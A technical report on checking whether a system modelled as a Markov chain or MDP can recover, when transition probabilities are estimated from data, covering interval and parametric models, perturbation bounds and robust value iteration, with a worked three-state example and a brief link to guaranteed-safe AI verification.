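# Verifying recoverability when transition probabilities are uncertain

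## Recoverability in a Markov model and where its probabilities come from

A system is recoverable from a state if it can get back to an acceptable one. Engineers want to know whether a power grid can recover after a line fails, or a robot after it leaves its route. Sometimes they need recovery to be certain, but a probability of 0.95 may be enough. To calculate whether a system is recoverable, they need a model of how it changes state. They often use a Markov model, in which the next state depends only on the present state and chance.

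People often estimate the transition probabilities from a record of the system's past behavior. A move that never occurred in the record gets probability zero, so the calculation treats it as impossible when it may only be rare. This matters for recoverability because a single small probability of getting stuck can make return likely rather than certain.

### States, policies and two kinds of question

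A Markov chain consists of a set of states (finite here) and, for each state, fixed probabilities of moving to each state at the next step. The support of a state is the set of next states with probability above zero. An absorbing state is one that the system never leaves, so its support contains only itself.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, adds an agent who chooses an action in each state, and the action determines the transition probabilities. A policy assigns an action to each state, possibly depending on the history. Fixing the policy turns the MDP back into a Markov chain, as Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey of models with uncertain probabilities. In what follows, either the recovery policy is already fixed or the analyst picks the one that does best in the worst case.

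The target set contains the acceptable states the system must return to. The recovery probability of a state is the probability of ever reaching the target set from that state; *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026) defines such a quantity as the total probability of all paths that reach the set. This definition sets no deadline, so a system that needs a million steps still counts as recovering. Recovery is certain if the probability is exactly 1, a condition known as almost-sure reachability.

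Whether the recovery probability is exactly 0 or exactly 1 is a qualitative question. In a finite Markov chain, the answer depends only on the supports, meaning which transitions have a probability above zero. The recovery probability is 1 exactly when the target set can be reached from every state the chain can visit before entering it. A transition with probability one in a billion therefore matters as much as one with probability one half. Whether the recovery probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.95 is a quantitative question, and the answer also depends on the sizes of the transition probabilities.

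Both kinds of question go back to the early days of probabilistic model checking, the automatic verification of systems that involve chance. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes its early use on randomised network algorithms. Some of these were self-stabilising, which means that the network returns to a legitimate configuration from a faulty one. Such algorithms can be hard to analyse. In 2005 McIver and Morgan conjectured which starting configurations of one of them, due to Herman, take longest to stabilise on average, and the proof took more than ten years. But the programmer sets the coin-flip probabilities in these algorithms, so nobody has to estimate them, as someone must for a physical system or one that involves people.

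### A disturbed system with two exits

Three states are enough to show the problem. N is normal operation and the only member of the target set, D is a disturbed state, and L is an absorbing lost state. At each step from D, the system returns to N with probability *r*, moves to L with probability *l*, and otherwise stays in D.

Write *h* for the recovery probability from D. From N the recovery probability is 1, since the system is already there, and from L it is 0. One step after D the system is in one of the three states, so

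*h* = *r* · 1 + *l* · 0 + (1 − *r* − *l*) · *h*.

Bringing the last term to the left gives (*r* + *l*) · *h* = *r*, and so, as long as *r* and *l* are not both zero,

*h* = *r* / (*r* + *l*).

Summing over paths gives the same result. The system stays in D for *k* steps and then returns with probability (1 − *r* − *l*)^*k* · *r*, and these terms form a geometric series that sums to *r*/(*r* + *l*). If *r* and *l* are both zero, the equation becomes *h* = *h*, which every probability satisfies. The correct answer is then the smallest solution, 0, because the system never leaves D. Value iteration, the standard algorithm, finds this solution by starting from 0 outside the target set and applying the equation repeatedly.

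The formula does not include the probability of staying in D. A system that stays there for a thousand steps is as likely to recover as one that stays for two, provided that the ratio of *l* to *r* is the same. A recovery probability of at least 0.95 requires *l* to be at most *r*/19, and certain recovery requires *l* to be zero and *r* to be positive.

Observers have recorded 1,000 steps from D. The system returned to N 100 times, stayed in D 900 times and never fell into L. Dividing each count by 1,000 gives *r* = 0.1 and *l* = 0. These estimates define the naive model, in which recovery is certain because its probability is 0.1/0.1 = 1.

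Suppose that the true *l* is 0.001. The recovery probability is then 0.1/0.101, or about 0.990, instead of the 1 given by the naive model. A user with a threshold of 0.95 would still accept the system, but the naive model would mislead a user who needs certainty. The difference can also matter because disturbances tend to recur after the system reaches N. If the system must survive 100 of them, each with an independent recovery probability of 0.990, its chance of doing so is about 37%, compared with 100% under the naive model.

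### How the estimates go wrong

The obvious source of error is the size of the sample. In *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, a report comparing verification software, Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024) warn that single-number estimates from data carry statistical error and that the best policy is usually sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. Suilen and colleagues add that the errors can accumulate along a path through the model. In the example, the usual formula gives the estimate *r* = 0.1 a standard error of about 0.0095, so the true value plausibly lies between 0.08 and 0.12. This uncertainty doesn't affect the naive answer, which is 1 for any positive *r*. The error that matters is in the estimate of *l*. The same formula gives that estimate a standard error of exactly zero, which is absurd, because a record of 1,000 steps would contain no loss about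 37% of the time even if the true *l* were 0.001.

A longer record fixes some of this, but only if the system keeps behaving as it did, and it may not if its environment changes. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, a drone's transition probabilities depend on the day's weather. Even a long record from calm days provides little information about flying in a storm, and probabilities averaged over all weather conditions may not be right for any actual day.

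Merging states causes an error that is harder to see in the data. Modellers often merge states because the full list is too long to compute with or because their sensors cannot tell two states apart. Suppose D covers mild and severe disturbances, and neither kind turns into the other. From a mild disturbance, the system returns with probability 0.1 per step and never gets lost. From a severe one, it returns with probability 0.05 per step and gets lost with probability 0.01. If 990 of the 1,000 recorded steps came from mild disturbances and 10 from severe ones, we would expect about 100 returns and have about a 90% chance of seeing no losses, which is consistent with the record. Yet the probability of recovery after a severe disturbance is 0.05/0.06, or five in six. No single pair of values for *r* and *l* is correct for D, because the right values depend on which kind of disturbance has occurred.

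A model can also omit outcomes entirely. The naive model includes L with probability zero, which a reviewer might question. Had the modellers never thought of L, they would have written a model with only N and D, the same 1,000 steps would have fitted it perfectly, and the recovery probability would again have been 1. This report calls the probability of outcomes that the model does not list *unmodeled probability*. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026), on models for machines that act in the physical world, counts missing variables, omitted relations and wrong model structure among the sources of uncertainty, and concludes that any finding of safety is conditional on the model's assumptions. The standard MDP also assumes that the decision maker knows every state and every action. *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010) drops that assumption. Its example is a first-time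 video-game player who thinks of pressing the arrow keys but doesn't know that moving the eyes is also an action. It proposes a special "explore" action by which the decision maker may discover new actions. This remedy is awkward when the thing to discover is an absorbing lost state, because a system that discovers the state by entering it cannot leave.

### Intervals and parameters

An interval model replaces each transition probability with a lower and an upper bound. For D, *r* might lie between 0.08 and 0.12 and *l* between 0 and 0.004, with staying in D taking up the rest. The model then represents every Markov chain that fits within the bounds. To get an answer that holds for all of them, the analyst imagines an opponent, called nature in the literature, who picks the worst probabilities the bounds allow. Here those are the lowest *r* and the highest *l*, which give a recovery probability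 of 0.08/0.084, or about 0.952. The system still passes the threshold of 0.95, but recovery can no longer be claimed as certain. Intervals suit several of the errors above. Statisticians can derive them from finite samples, and for merged states they can span the values of all the states inside the merger. Merging the mild and severe disturbances, for example, gives 0.05 to 0.1 for *r* and 0 to 0.01 for *l*. PRISM, a widely used model checker, accepts intervals in place of exact probabilities. However, the definition that Suilen and colleagues give allows a lower bound of zero only where the upper bound is also zero, so that every transition either definitely exists or definitely does not. The natural interval for a loss that nobody has observed, from zero to a small number, breaks this rule. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that a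 zero lower bound lets the environment suppress a transition, and that some ways of merging states produce such bounds while others avoid them.

In a parametric model, transition probabilities are formulas in a few unknown parameters instead of intervals, and several transitions may share a parameter. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) illustrates this with a procedure that imitates a die by flipping two coins of unknown bias. Each bias appears in many places in the model because the same coin is flipped repeatedly. For the disturbed system, suppose that a repair attempt takes place with probability 0.1 at each step from D, and that an attempt either succeeds, with probability *x*, or wrecks the system. Then *r* = 0.1*x* and *l* = 0.1(1 − *x*), and the recovery probability is *x*. The evidence about *x* comes only from the 100 repair attempts, all of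 which succeeded, and the 900 stays have no bearing on it. If the same repair mechanism serves other disturbed states, *x* appears in their transitions too, and separate intervals for each transition would lose that connection. A parametric model requires knowing the formulas, which an engineer who understands the repair may well be able to supply, but which cannot be read from a table of counts alone.

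### Proofs that hold relative to a world model

These questions have become pressing in one branch of AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees built from three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable proof that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

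The N, D, L example fits this scheme. Suppose the specification requires the system to recover from D with probability 1, and the world model is the naive one. A verifier can then produce a flawless proof, and the system can still end up in L. Better proof checking would not help, because the error is in the modellers' value for *l*. Testing the model's forecasts would not reliably help either. On the 1,000 recorded steps, the naive model predicts slightly better than the model with *l* = 0.001, because it assigns no probability to a loss that did not occur. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, makes the general point that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in a model can lead to unsafe decisions.

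So a guarantee of this kind needs a world model that represents its own uncertainty. *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme run by the British government research agency ARIA, funds theory teams to represent different sources of uncertainty and to build models that soundly over-approximate the real system, meaning that they include all of its possible behaviours. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann asks for a framework that allows both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty puts a probability distribution over the unknown quantity, such as *x* in the repair example. Knightian uncertainty gives a range of possibilities, such as an interval for *l*, without assigning probabilities to them. Ammann also expects that, as machines take over the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which people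 will have to audit carefully.

The thesis includes run-time monitoring as a second safeguard, which checks whether new observations still agree with the model. A monitor might detect that disturbances have begun to last longer than the model predicts, and warn that the environment has changed while the system is still in D. But if the model wrongly assumes that *l* is zero, the first observation to directly contradict that assumption is the step into L, from which the system cannot recover.

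## Theorems on how errors in the probabilities change the recovery probability

In the disturbed system, an error of 0.001 in *l* lowered the recovery probability from 1 to 0.990, which many users could accept. In other systems, an error of the same size can change it from 0 to 1, or from 1 to almost 0. Researchers have proved several bounds on the change, but each requires some condition, such as the model listing the right transitions or the system having a deadline for returning.

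### Models that list the right transitions

Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, compared two models that have the same states and the same supports and differ only in how probable the transitions are. Let *e* be the largest difference between a transition probability in one model and the same probability in the other, let p_min be the smallest positive transition probability in either model, and let |S| be the number of states. Then the recovery probabilities from any given state differ by at most

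(1 + *e*/p_min)^(2|S|) − 1.

Chatterjee's own statement of the theorem uses the smallest positive probability in only one of the models. The smallest in the other model may be lower by at most *e*, so a formula in the appendix divides by p_min − *e* instead. The bound goes to zero as *e* does, so the recovery probability is continuous as long as the supports stay fixed. The theorem also covers two-player games and a much wider class of goals, such as returning to the target set infinitely often.

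In practice, the bound is useful only when the probabilities are known very precisely. For a model with 10 states and p_min = 0.01, an error of 0.0001 gives a bound of 1.01^20 − 1, or about 0.22. An error of 0.001 gives 1.1^20 − 1, or about 5.7, which is useless because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The bound passes 1 at an error of about 0.00035. Reducing it to 0.01 requires knowing every probability to within about 0.000005, and estimating a probability near 0.01 with a standard error that small takes roughly 400 million observations.

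The proof relies on a formula of Freidlin and Wentzell for the probability that a Markov chain leaves a set of states by a particular exit. Here the set contains all the states outside the target set from which return is still possible. A combination assigns one possible next state to each state in this set. The formula uses only the combinations without a loop, so following the assigned transitions always leads out of the set. The weight of a combination is the product of the probabilities of its transitions. The recovery probability is the total weight of the loop-free combinations that lead from the starting state to the target set, divided by the total weight of all loop-free combinations.

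In the disturbed system only D has to pick. It can pick N, with weight *r*, or L, with weight *l*. Picking D itself would make a loop. The formula therefore gives *r*/(*r* + *l*), as before. Now suppose there are two disturbed states. D₁ returns with probability *r*₁, gets lost with probability *l*₁ and moves to D₂ with probability *u*, while D₂ returns with probability *r*₂, gets lost with probability *l*₂ and moves to D₁ with probability *w*. The recovery probability from D₁ is

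[*r*₁(*r*₂ + *l*₂ + *w*) + *u* · *r*₂] / [(*r*₁ + *l*₁)(*r*₂ + *l*₂ + *w*) + *u*(*r*₂ + *l*₂)].

The product *u* · *w* does not appear, because D₁ picking D₂ and D₂ picking D₁ would make a loop.

The proof depends on these formulas having no minus signs, because terms with opposite signs might nearly cancel, and a small change in each could then change the sum by a large factor. Suppose every transition probability changes by a factor of at most 1 + *x*. A product of up to |S| of them then changes by a factor of at most (1 + *x*)^|S|, and so does a sum of such products. The numerator and denominator may change in opposite directions, so their ratio changes by a factor of at most (1 + *x*)^(2|S|). Since the recovery probability is at most 1, it changes by at most (1 + *x*)^(2|S|) − 1. An error of *e* in a probability of at least p_min is a relative error of at most *e*/p_min, so we can use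 *x* = *e*/p_min. The argument fails when a probability goes from zero to something positive, because the relative error is then infinite.

The same formula gives a more useful bound on the odds of recovery. The denominator is the weight of the combinations that lead to the target set plus the weight of those that lead to a state of no return. The odds are the ratio of these two weights, so they too change by a factor of at most (1 + *x*)^(2|S|). In the example with an error of 0.001, where the original bound is useless, this factor is about 6.7. If the model gives a recovery probability of 0.99, which is odds of 99 to 1, the true odds are at least 14.7 to 1 and the true probability is at least 0.936. If the model gives 0.95, the true probability is only guaranteed to be at least 0.74.

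The effect of an error can indeed grow with the number of states, as Chatterjee shows with a walk along a line of 2*n* + 1 states that stops at either end. From the middle, a fair walk reaches the left end first with probability 1/2. If each step goes left with probability 1/2 + *e* instead, the probability becomes about 1/2 + *n* · *e*. On a line of 101 states, an error of 0.001 raises this probability from 0.50 to 0.55. The theorem's bound on the change is about 0.50 here, ten times the actual change, but no bound that ignored the length of the line could be correct.

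When an agent chooses the actions, errors can also lead it to choose a bad policy. Chatterjee proves that a policy computed from the wrong model is still nearly optimal in the right one if the supports agree and the errors are small enough. The proof uses the bound twice, once for the value of the chosen policy and once for the best value available. With 10 states and p_min = 0.01, errors of up to about six in a million leave the policy's recovery probability at most 0.05 below the best available.

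### Models that leave a transition out

Chatterjee argues that the assumption of equal supports is often realistic, because engineers usually know which variables a step can change and only have to estimate the probabilities. This is plausible for software, but less so for the naive model of the disturbed system, whose support came from a table of counts.

Chatterjee also shows that the theorem fails without the assumption. For example, if states *s*₀ and *s*₁ are both absorbing and *s*₁ is the target, the recovery probability from *s*₀ is 0. If the system instead moves from *s*₀ to *s*₁ with positive probability *e* at each step, the recovery probability is 1, however small *e* is, because the system eventually moves to *s*₁.

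In this example the modellers missed a way back, so they wrongly call the system unrecoverable and might scrap a machine that only needed time. If they miss a way to get lost, they wrongly call the system recoverable, and an operator who trusts them may let it enter D when there was a safer option. This second mistake is usually worse for safety, and modellers could easily make it after seeing 1,000 steps without a loss.

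The formula *r*/(*r* + *l*) shows how much the recovery probability can fall when a model omits a way to get lost. With *r* = 0.01, raising *l* from 0 to 0.001 lowers the recovery probability from 1 to 0.909, and raising it to 0.01 lowers it to 0.5. With *r* = 0.1, an *l* of 0.001 lowers it by only 0.010, because the system spends about a tenth as long in D, where it risks getting lost at every step. The effect depends on the size of the error relative to *r*, so knowing that the transition probabilities are accurate to within 0.001 is not enough to tell how reliable the recovery probability is. If the model omits both exits from D, the true recovery probability can be anything from 0 to 1, since it depends on the ratio of two numbers that the model sets to zero.

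For a fixed positive *r*, however, the recovery probability falls smoothly as *l* rises from zero, though it is below 1 for any positive *l*. The two-state example has a jump because its new transition leads out of a set of states that is inescapable in the model. Missing a way to get lost can also cause a jump if disturbances keep recurring and the system has to survive all of them. In the naive model, the system alternates between N and D forever, so these states form an inescapable set and the probability of surviving every disturbance is 1, but it drops to 0 for any positive *l*.

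*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) discusses an example in which this jump leads an agent to choose the wrong action. The agent wants to stay in a safe state forever and has two actions, each with its own trap. One action never leads to its trap, and the other does so with a small probability each time it is used. If the agent mixes up the two actions, the policy it computes as best is certain to fail eventually. Unless the agent knows a positive lower bound on the small probability, it cannot fix in advance a number of trials that will reliably distinguish the actions.

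Probability intervals that start at zero allow for both missed paths to recovery and missed paths to unrecoverable states, so they need their own algorithms.

### Deadlines and average recovery times

If the system must return within *k* steps, the change in the recovery probability can be bounded even when the two models have different supports. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Let *d* be the largest such distance, over all states, between the two models' next-state distributions. The probability of returning within *k* steps then changes by at most *k* · *d*. For example, raising *l* from 0 to 0.001 and lowering the probability of staying in D by the same amount gives *d* = 0.001.

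To prove this, we run both models from the same state and use a shared random draw to choose the next state in each. Two distributions at total variation distance *d* have probability 1 − *d* in common, so the draw can send both runs to the same state with at least that probability. The same holds at each later step as long as the runs are still together. The probability that they separate within the first *k* steps is therefore at most *k* · *d*. If they stay together, either both reach the target set in time or neither does, so the two probabilities of returning in time differ by at most *k* · *d*.

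The two-state example shows why the recovery probability jumps. Suppose the system leaves *s*₀ with a probability of one in a million per step. Its probability of having reached the target is about 0.001 after 1,000 steps, 0.63 after a million and 0.99995 after ten million. This probability goes to 0 as the error does if the deadline is fixed, but approaches 1 as the deadline is extended if the error is fixed. The recovery probability has no deadline, so any nonzero error, however small, changes it from 0 to 1.

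The bound can be loose. With *r* = 0.1 and a deadline of 50 steps, the naive model gives a 0.995 probability of returning in time. If *l* is 0.001, the correct probability is 0.985. The bound allows a difference of 0.05, five times the actual difference, because it adds up the error over all 50 steps, although most disturbances end much sooner.

The side-by-side argument also gives a bound without a deadline. Suppose that in the model the system is certain to return and takes *T* steps on average. The two runs then have on average only *T* steps in which to separate before the model's run returns, so the true recovery probability is at least 1 − *T* · *d*. Take an error of 0.001. For *r* = 0.1, the average is 10 steps and the bound is 0.99. For *r* = 0.01, the average is 100 steps and the bound is 0.90, while the true value is 0.909. An analyst can therefore check a claim of certain recovery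 by calculating *T* from the model and considering how large *d* might be. No such check exists for a claim that the system is unrecoverable, because the average time to return in that model is infinite.

Some theorems for unlimited time require the influence of the starting state to fade. *Robust PCTL Model Checking* (D'Innocenzo, Abate and Katoen, 2012) uses the coefficient of ergodicity, which is the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions of any two states in the same model. If it is below 1, the effect of old errors fades, and the error in the long-run distribution is at most the one-step error divided by 1 minus the coefficient. This bound does not apply to a recovery model that has both an absorbing lost state, which the system never leaves, and a target state where the analysis ends. These two states have no next state in common, so the coefficient is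 exactly 1 and the bound would divide by zero.

The situation is better if repair is always possible. *A Critical Account of Perturbation Analysis of Markov Chains* (Abbas, Berkhout and Heidergott, 2016) studies how errors change the long-run share of time that a system spends in each state. One of its two-state examples can stand for a machine that breaks down with probability *p* per step and returns to service with probability *q*. In the long run, the machine works for a share *q*/(*p* + *q*) of the time. An error of *e* in either *p* or *q* changes this share by at most *e*/(*p* + *q*). With *p* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.01, an error of 0.001 can change the share by up to 0.091. The bound gets worse as both probabilities shrink, because the effect of an error has more time to build up when the machine rarely changes state. The models with and without the error must each have a single long-run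 distribution, but they need not have the same support.

### Discounting late returns

A third way to remove the jump is to give later events less weight. *Model Checking Discounted Temporal Properties* (2003) describes the ordinary yes-or-no analysis of such systems as fragile, because a small change in the model can reverse the verdict. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar (2003), in *Discounting the future in systems theory*, proposed borrowing the discount factor from economics. A payoff worth 1 today is worth *a* if it comes tomorrow and *a*² if it comes the day after, for some *a* between 0 and 1. They show that with discounting, a small change in the system can cause only a small change in its properties.

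De Alfaro (2003), in *Quantitative Verification and Control via the Mu-Calculus*, explains how this works for reaching a target. A return after *k* steps scores *a*^*k*, and a run that never returns scores 0. The value of a state is the average score. For the disturbed system, the value *v* of D satisfies

Solving *v* = *a* · [*r* + (1 − *r* − *l*) · *v*] for *v* gives *v* = *a* · *r* / [1 − *a*(1 − *r* − *l*)].

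The denominator is never zero, even if *r* and *l* are both zero. In the two-state example with *a* = 0.99, an error of one in a million now moves the value from 0 to about 0.0001 instead of from 0 to 1.

The side-by-side argument gives a bound that holds whatever the supports. If the two runs separate at step *k*, their scores differ by at most *a*^*k*. Averaging over the separation time shows that the values differ by at most *a* · *d* / [1 − *a*(1 − *d*)]. The two-state example attains this bound. For small errors the bound is close to *d* · *a*/(1 − *a*), so a discount factor of 0.99 has roughly the same effect as a deadline of 100 steps.

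The simulation lemma is a similar result used in training AI agents that collect a reward at every step. It limits how far the discounted total reward can differ between a real environment and a model of it. The usual proof, repeated in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), writes the difference as a discounted sum of one-step errors. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a bound equal to the average total variation error along the model's own runs, multiplied by 2*a*/(1 − *a*)². For *a* = 0.99 this factor is 19,800, while the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is useless once the average error passes about 0.005. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel (2024) attributes this to the loose treatment of how probability errors compound,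 and derives a bound that grows sublinearly with the transition error and cannot be improved even in its constants.

The drawback of discounting is that the value depends on how quickly a system recovers as well as on whether it recovers. With *a* = 0.99, a slow system with *r* = 0.001 and *l* = 0 has a value of only 0.09, although it is certain to return, after 1,000 steps on average. A fast system with *r* = 0.5 and *l* = 0.05 has a value of 0.89, although it gets lost in one disturbance out of eleven. Someone who cares about permanent loss would prefer the slow system, despite its much lower discounted value. Moving *a* towards 1 helps, because the discounted values approach the ordinary recovery probabilities, as de Alfaro shows. But the values then become sensitive to small errors again. At *a* = 0.999999, an error of one in a million can change the value by about a half.

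The discounted value is sometimes the right one to use. De Alfaro points out that the ordinary definition counts a system as reaching its target even if this takes far longer than the system can be expected to last. The discounted value is the probability of returning before a random shutdown that happens with probability 1 − *a* at each step. Engineers who know roughly how long the equipment will last can choose *a* to match, but they should not choose it merely to make the answer stable.

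A fixed deadline is easier to explain to users, but Alur and colleagues note that it removes the difference between "returns again and again" and "eventually returns for good". Both then mean that the system is in the target set at the last step.

### Slopes of the recovery probability

The bounds so far cover the worst case over all models within a certain distance. If the errors are small, an analyst may prefer to know how steeply the recovery probability changes around the estimated model. Su and Rosenblum (2013), in *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems*, measure this with a condition number. If the absolute changes in the transition probabilities from one state add up to a small total, the recovery probability changes by at most about the condition number times that total. The condition number is half the difference between the largest and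 smallest derivatives of the recovery probability with respect to these transition probabilities, because any increase in some of them must be matched by an equal decrease in others.

For D, the condition number is 1/[2(*r* + *l*)], which is about 4.95 when *r* = 0.1 and *l* = 0.001. Shifting 0.0005 from *l* to *r* is a total change of 0.001, so the recovery probability should change by about 0.00495, and it does rise by that much, from 0.9901 to 0.9950. With *r* = 0.01 and the same *l*, the condition number is about 45.

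Su and Rosenblum tested the method on two small models. In the first, a frog hops between four rocks. Its probability of reaching the fourth rock without landing on the third is 0.5, and the condition number is 0.3125. They changed the probabilities of the frog's jumps from the first rock by a total of 0.004 in several ways. The method predicts a change of at most 0.00125, and the actual changes ranged from 0 to 0.00125. The second model describes a network protocol in which a device picks an address and sends up to four messages to check that nobody else is using it. The uncertain probability is the chance that a message or its reply gets lost. The largest of the three changes they tried moved the result by 0.000048, just over the predicted limit of 0.000047. They conclude that condition numbers predict the bounds "adequately, although not rigorously". Because the result can exceed the predicted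 limit, even slightly, a proof cannot rely on a condition number unless it also bounds the error of the straight-line approximation.

Chen, Feng and colleagues continued this line of work in *Perturbation analysis in verification of discrete-time Markov chains* (2014). *Asymptotic perturbation bounds for probabilistic model checking with empirically determined probability parameters* (2016), by the same four researchers, adds quadratic bounds to the linear ones and extends the analysis from reaching a target to more complicated goals. Analysts can take similar derivatives when several transitions share a parameter.

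Su and Rosenblum let only the non-zero probabilities vary, so their method makes the same assumption about support as Chatterjee's theorem. For the naive model, it gives a recovery probability of 1 under every permitted change. An analyst who suspects a transition to L has to add it by hand. The slope of the recovery probability at *l* = 0 is then −1/*r*, and the quadratic approximation is 1 − *l*/*r* + (*l*/*r*)². For *r* = 0.01 the results are as follows.

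| True *l* | Recovery probability | Linear approximation | Quadratic approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9901 | 0.9900 | 0.9901 |
| 0.001 | 0.909 | 0.900 | 0.910 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Both approximations are good while *l* is much smaller than *r*. When the two are equal, the linear approximation gives a recovery probability of 0 and the quadratic one gives 1, while the true value is 1/2. A slope can help an analyst decide which transition needs more data, but if *l* might be as large as *r*, the analyst has to calculate the recovery probability over the whole range.

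## Interval models: computing the worst-case recovery probability

With one disturbed state, the worst case is easy to find by hand, since it combines the lowest *r* with the highest *l*. It is much harder to find in a model with thousands of states. How bad a move is depends on the chance of recovery from the state it leads to, and that chance depends on the state's own uncertain transition probabilities. Interval models are popular largely because an efficient algorithm finds their worst case.

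An interval MDP gives each transition probability a lower and an upper bound. For each state and action, the model includes every distribution over the next states that satisfies these bounds. An interval Markov chain is the special case with one action in each state.

For the disturbed system, let *r* lie between 0.08 and 0.12, *l* between 0 and 0.003, and the probability of staying in D between 0.87 and 0.93. The upper bound on *l* is reasonable after 1,000 steps without a loss, since with any higher value, a run that long without a loss would occur less than 5% of the time. The interval for staying rules out nothing more, because the three probabilities add up to 1 and the other two intervals already force it to lie between 0.877 and 0.92.

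Jonsson and Larsen introduced interval Markov chains in 1991 to write specifications. A system met the specification if its probabilities lay within the bounds, so the intervals described what a designer would accept rather than an observer's uncertainty. Givan, Leach and Dean brought intervals into AI planning in 2000 with their "bounded-parameter" MDPs. In 2005, Nilim and El Ghaoui, and independently Iyengar, extended the approach from intervals to other sets of distributions, which gave the field its present name, robust MDPs. Their work dealt with deadlines and discounted rewards. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) reports that the few early papers on goals without a deadline or a discount, which include the recovery probability, covered only intervals.

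### Robust value iteration

Robust value iteration works like ordinary value iteration, repeatedly replacing each state's value by the average value of its next states, except that nature picks the probabilities before each average. For intervals, Suilen and colleagues set out nature's choice as a short procedure:

1. Sort the next states by their current value, worst first.
2. Give each next state its lower bound.
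3. Subtract the sum of the lower bounds from 1. The result is the probability still to hand out.
4. Raise the worst next state to its upper bound, then the second worst, and so on until nothing is left.

The state's new value is the average of the next states' values under these probabilities. After updating every state, the algorithm repeats with the new values, which may put the next states in a different order.

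In D the order is L, then D, then N, because L has value 0, N has value 1 and D is somewhere between. The lower bounds are 0, 0.87 and 0.08. They add up to 0.95, which leaves 0.05 to hand out. L takes 0.003 and reaches its upper bound. D has room for another 0.06, but only 0.047 remains, so staying gets 0.917. N gets nothing beyond its lower bound of 0.08. The update is therefore

new *h* = 0.08 + 0.917 · old *h*,

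and the values settle where the two sides agree, at *h* = 0.08/0.083, or about 0.964.

So the system meets a threshold of 0.95 for any transition probabilities within the intervals. It would still pass if the upper bound on *l* were 0.0042. It fails a requirement of certain recovery, because the intervals allow a positive *l*. The guarantee covers one disturbance. The worst-case probability of recovering from all of 100 independent disturbances is about 2.5%.

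Sorting the next states from best to worst gives the best case. N then gets 0.12, staying gets 0.88, and L gets 0, so recovery is certain. With these intervals, the recovery probability can be anywhere from 0.964 to 1.

Assigning spare probability to the worst states first minimizes the average recovery probability. If some of it were on one state while a worse state was still below its upper bound, moving a little to the worse state would lower the average. The procedure stops exactly when no such move remains.

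The average is lowest at one of the corners of the set of allowed distributions, and sorting finds that corner without checking them all. For a state with 20 next states, each with a probability between 0.04 and 0.06, the set has 184,756 corners, whereas sorting 20 numbers takes almost no time.

### When to stop

If D starts at 0, its value after *n* updates is the worst-case probability of returning within *n* steps. In this example, the value rises towards 0.964 without exceeding it, so each update gives a lower bound. A user whose threshold is 0.95 can stop at the 49th update, when the value passes 0.95.

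A threshold of 0.97 is harder to check because the values never reach it, and no finite number of updates from below can show that they never will. Showing this requires a second sequence that starts from 1 and decreases, using the same update with L fixed at 0.

| Updates | Value from below | Value from above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.0800 | 0.9970 |
| 2 | 0.1534 | 0.9942 |
| 10 | 0.5586 | 0.9791 |
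| 50 | 0.9512 | 0.9643 |
| 100 | 0.9637 | 0.9639 |

The upper value drops below 0.97 at the 21st update, which shows that the worst-case recovery probability is below 0.97. The gap between the upper and lower values limits how far off the answer can be at each update. This gap is multiplied by 0.917 with every update and falls below one in a million after 160 updates.

Many programs compute only the lower sequence and stop when an update changes the values by less than some tolerance. They can stop far too early if the system is slow. Suppose the modellers use time steps a thousand times shorter, making *r* and *l* a thousand times smaller. The worst-case recovery probability is still 0.964. But the first update moves the value of D from 0 to 0.00008, and a program with a tolerance of 0.0001 stops there. Even with a tolerance of one in a million, it stops at about 0.952.

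This error is safe because it makes recovery look less likely than it is. But if the analyst asks for the highest probability of ending up in L, the same kind of error understates the risk. The correct answer is 0.036. Working from below, the first update gives 0.000003, and the program with a tolerance of 0.0001 stops there and reports that value. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that PRISM uses this stopping rule and can therefore stop too early, although its answers agreed with theirs in the tests they ran.

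The upper sequence may not converge to the correct value if the agent can stay in a state forever. Suppose the agent in D has a second action, "wait", which keeps the system in D with certainty. Waiting forever never leads back to N, so the best worst-case recovery probability is still 0.964. But the upper sequence starts with D at 1, and waiting gives D its own previous value, so every update leaves the upper value at 1.

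Meggendorfer and colleagues solve this problem with a method from ordinary MDPs. The algorithm looks for end components, which are groups of states outside the target set where the agent can remain forever. It merges each group into a single state and deletes the actions that stay inside it. This does not lower the recovery probability, because staying inside never achieves recovery, and it guarantees that the two sequences meet. The merging is correct as long as nature cannot change which next states are possible.

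### Choosing the action

When the agent has several actions, the algorithm finds the worst-case transition probabilities for each one and keeps the action with the highest worst-case recovery probability. Suppose the agent can choose between two kinds of repair in D. The quick repair has the intervals used so far. The careful repair returns the system with a probability between 0.02 and 0.03 per step and loses it with a probability between 0 and 0.0005.

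If neither repair has ever lost the system, a model built from the counts gives both repairs a recovery probability of 1. In the interval model, the worst-case recovery probability is 0.02/0.0205, or about 0.976, for the careful repair and 0.964 for the quick one, so only the careful repair meets a threshold of 0.97.

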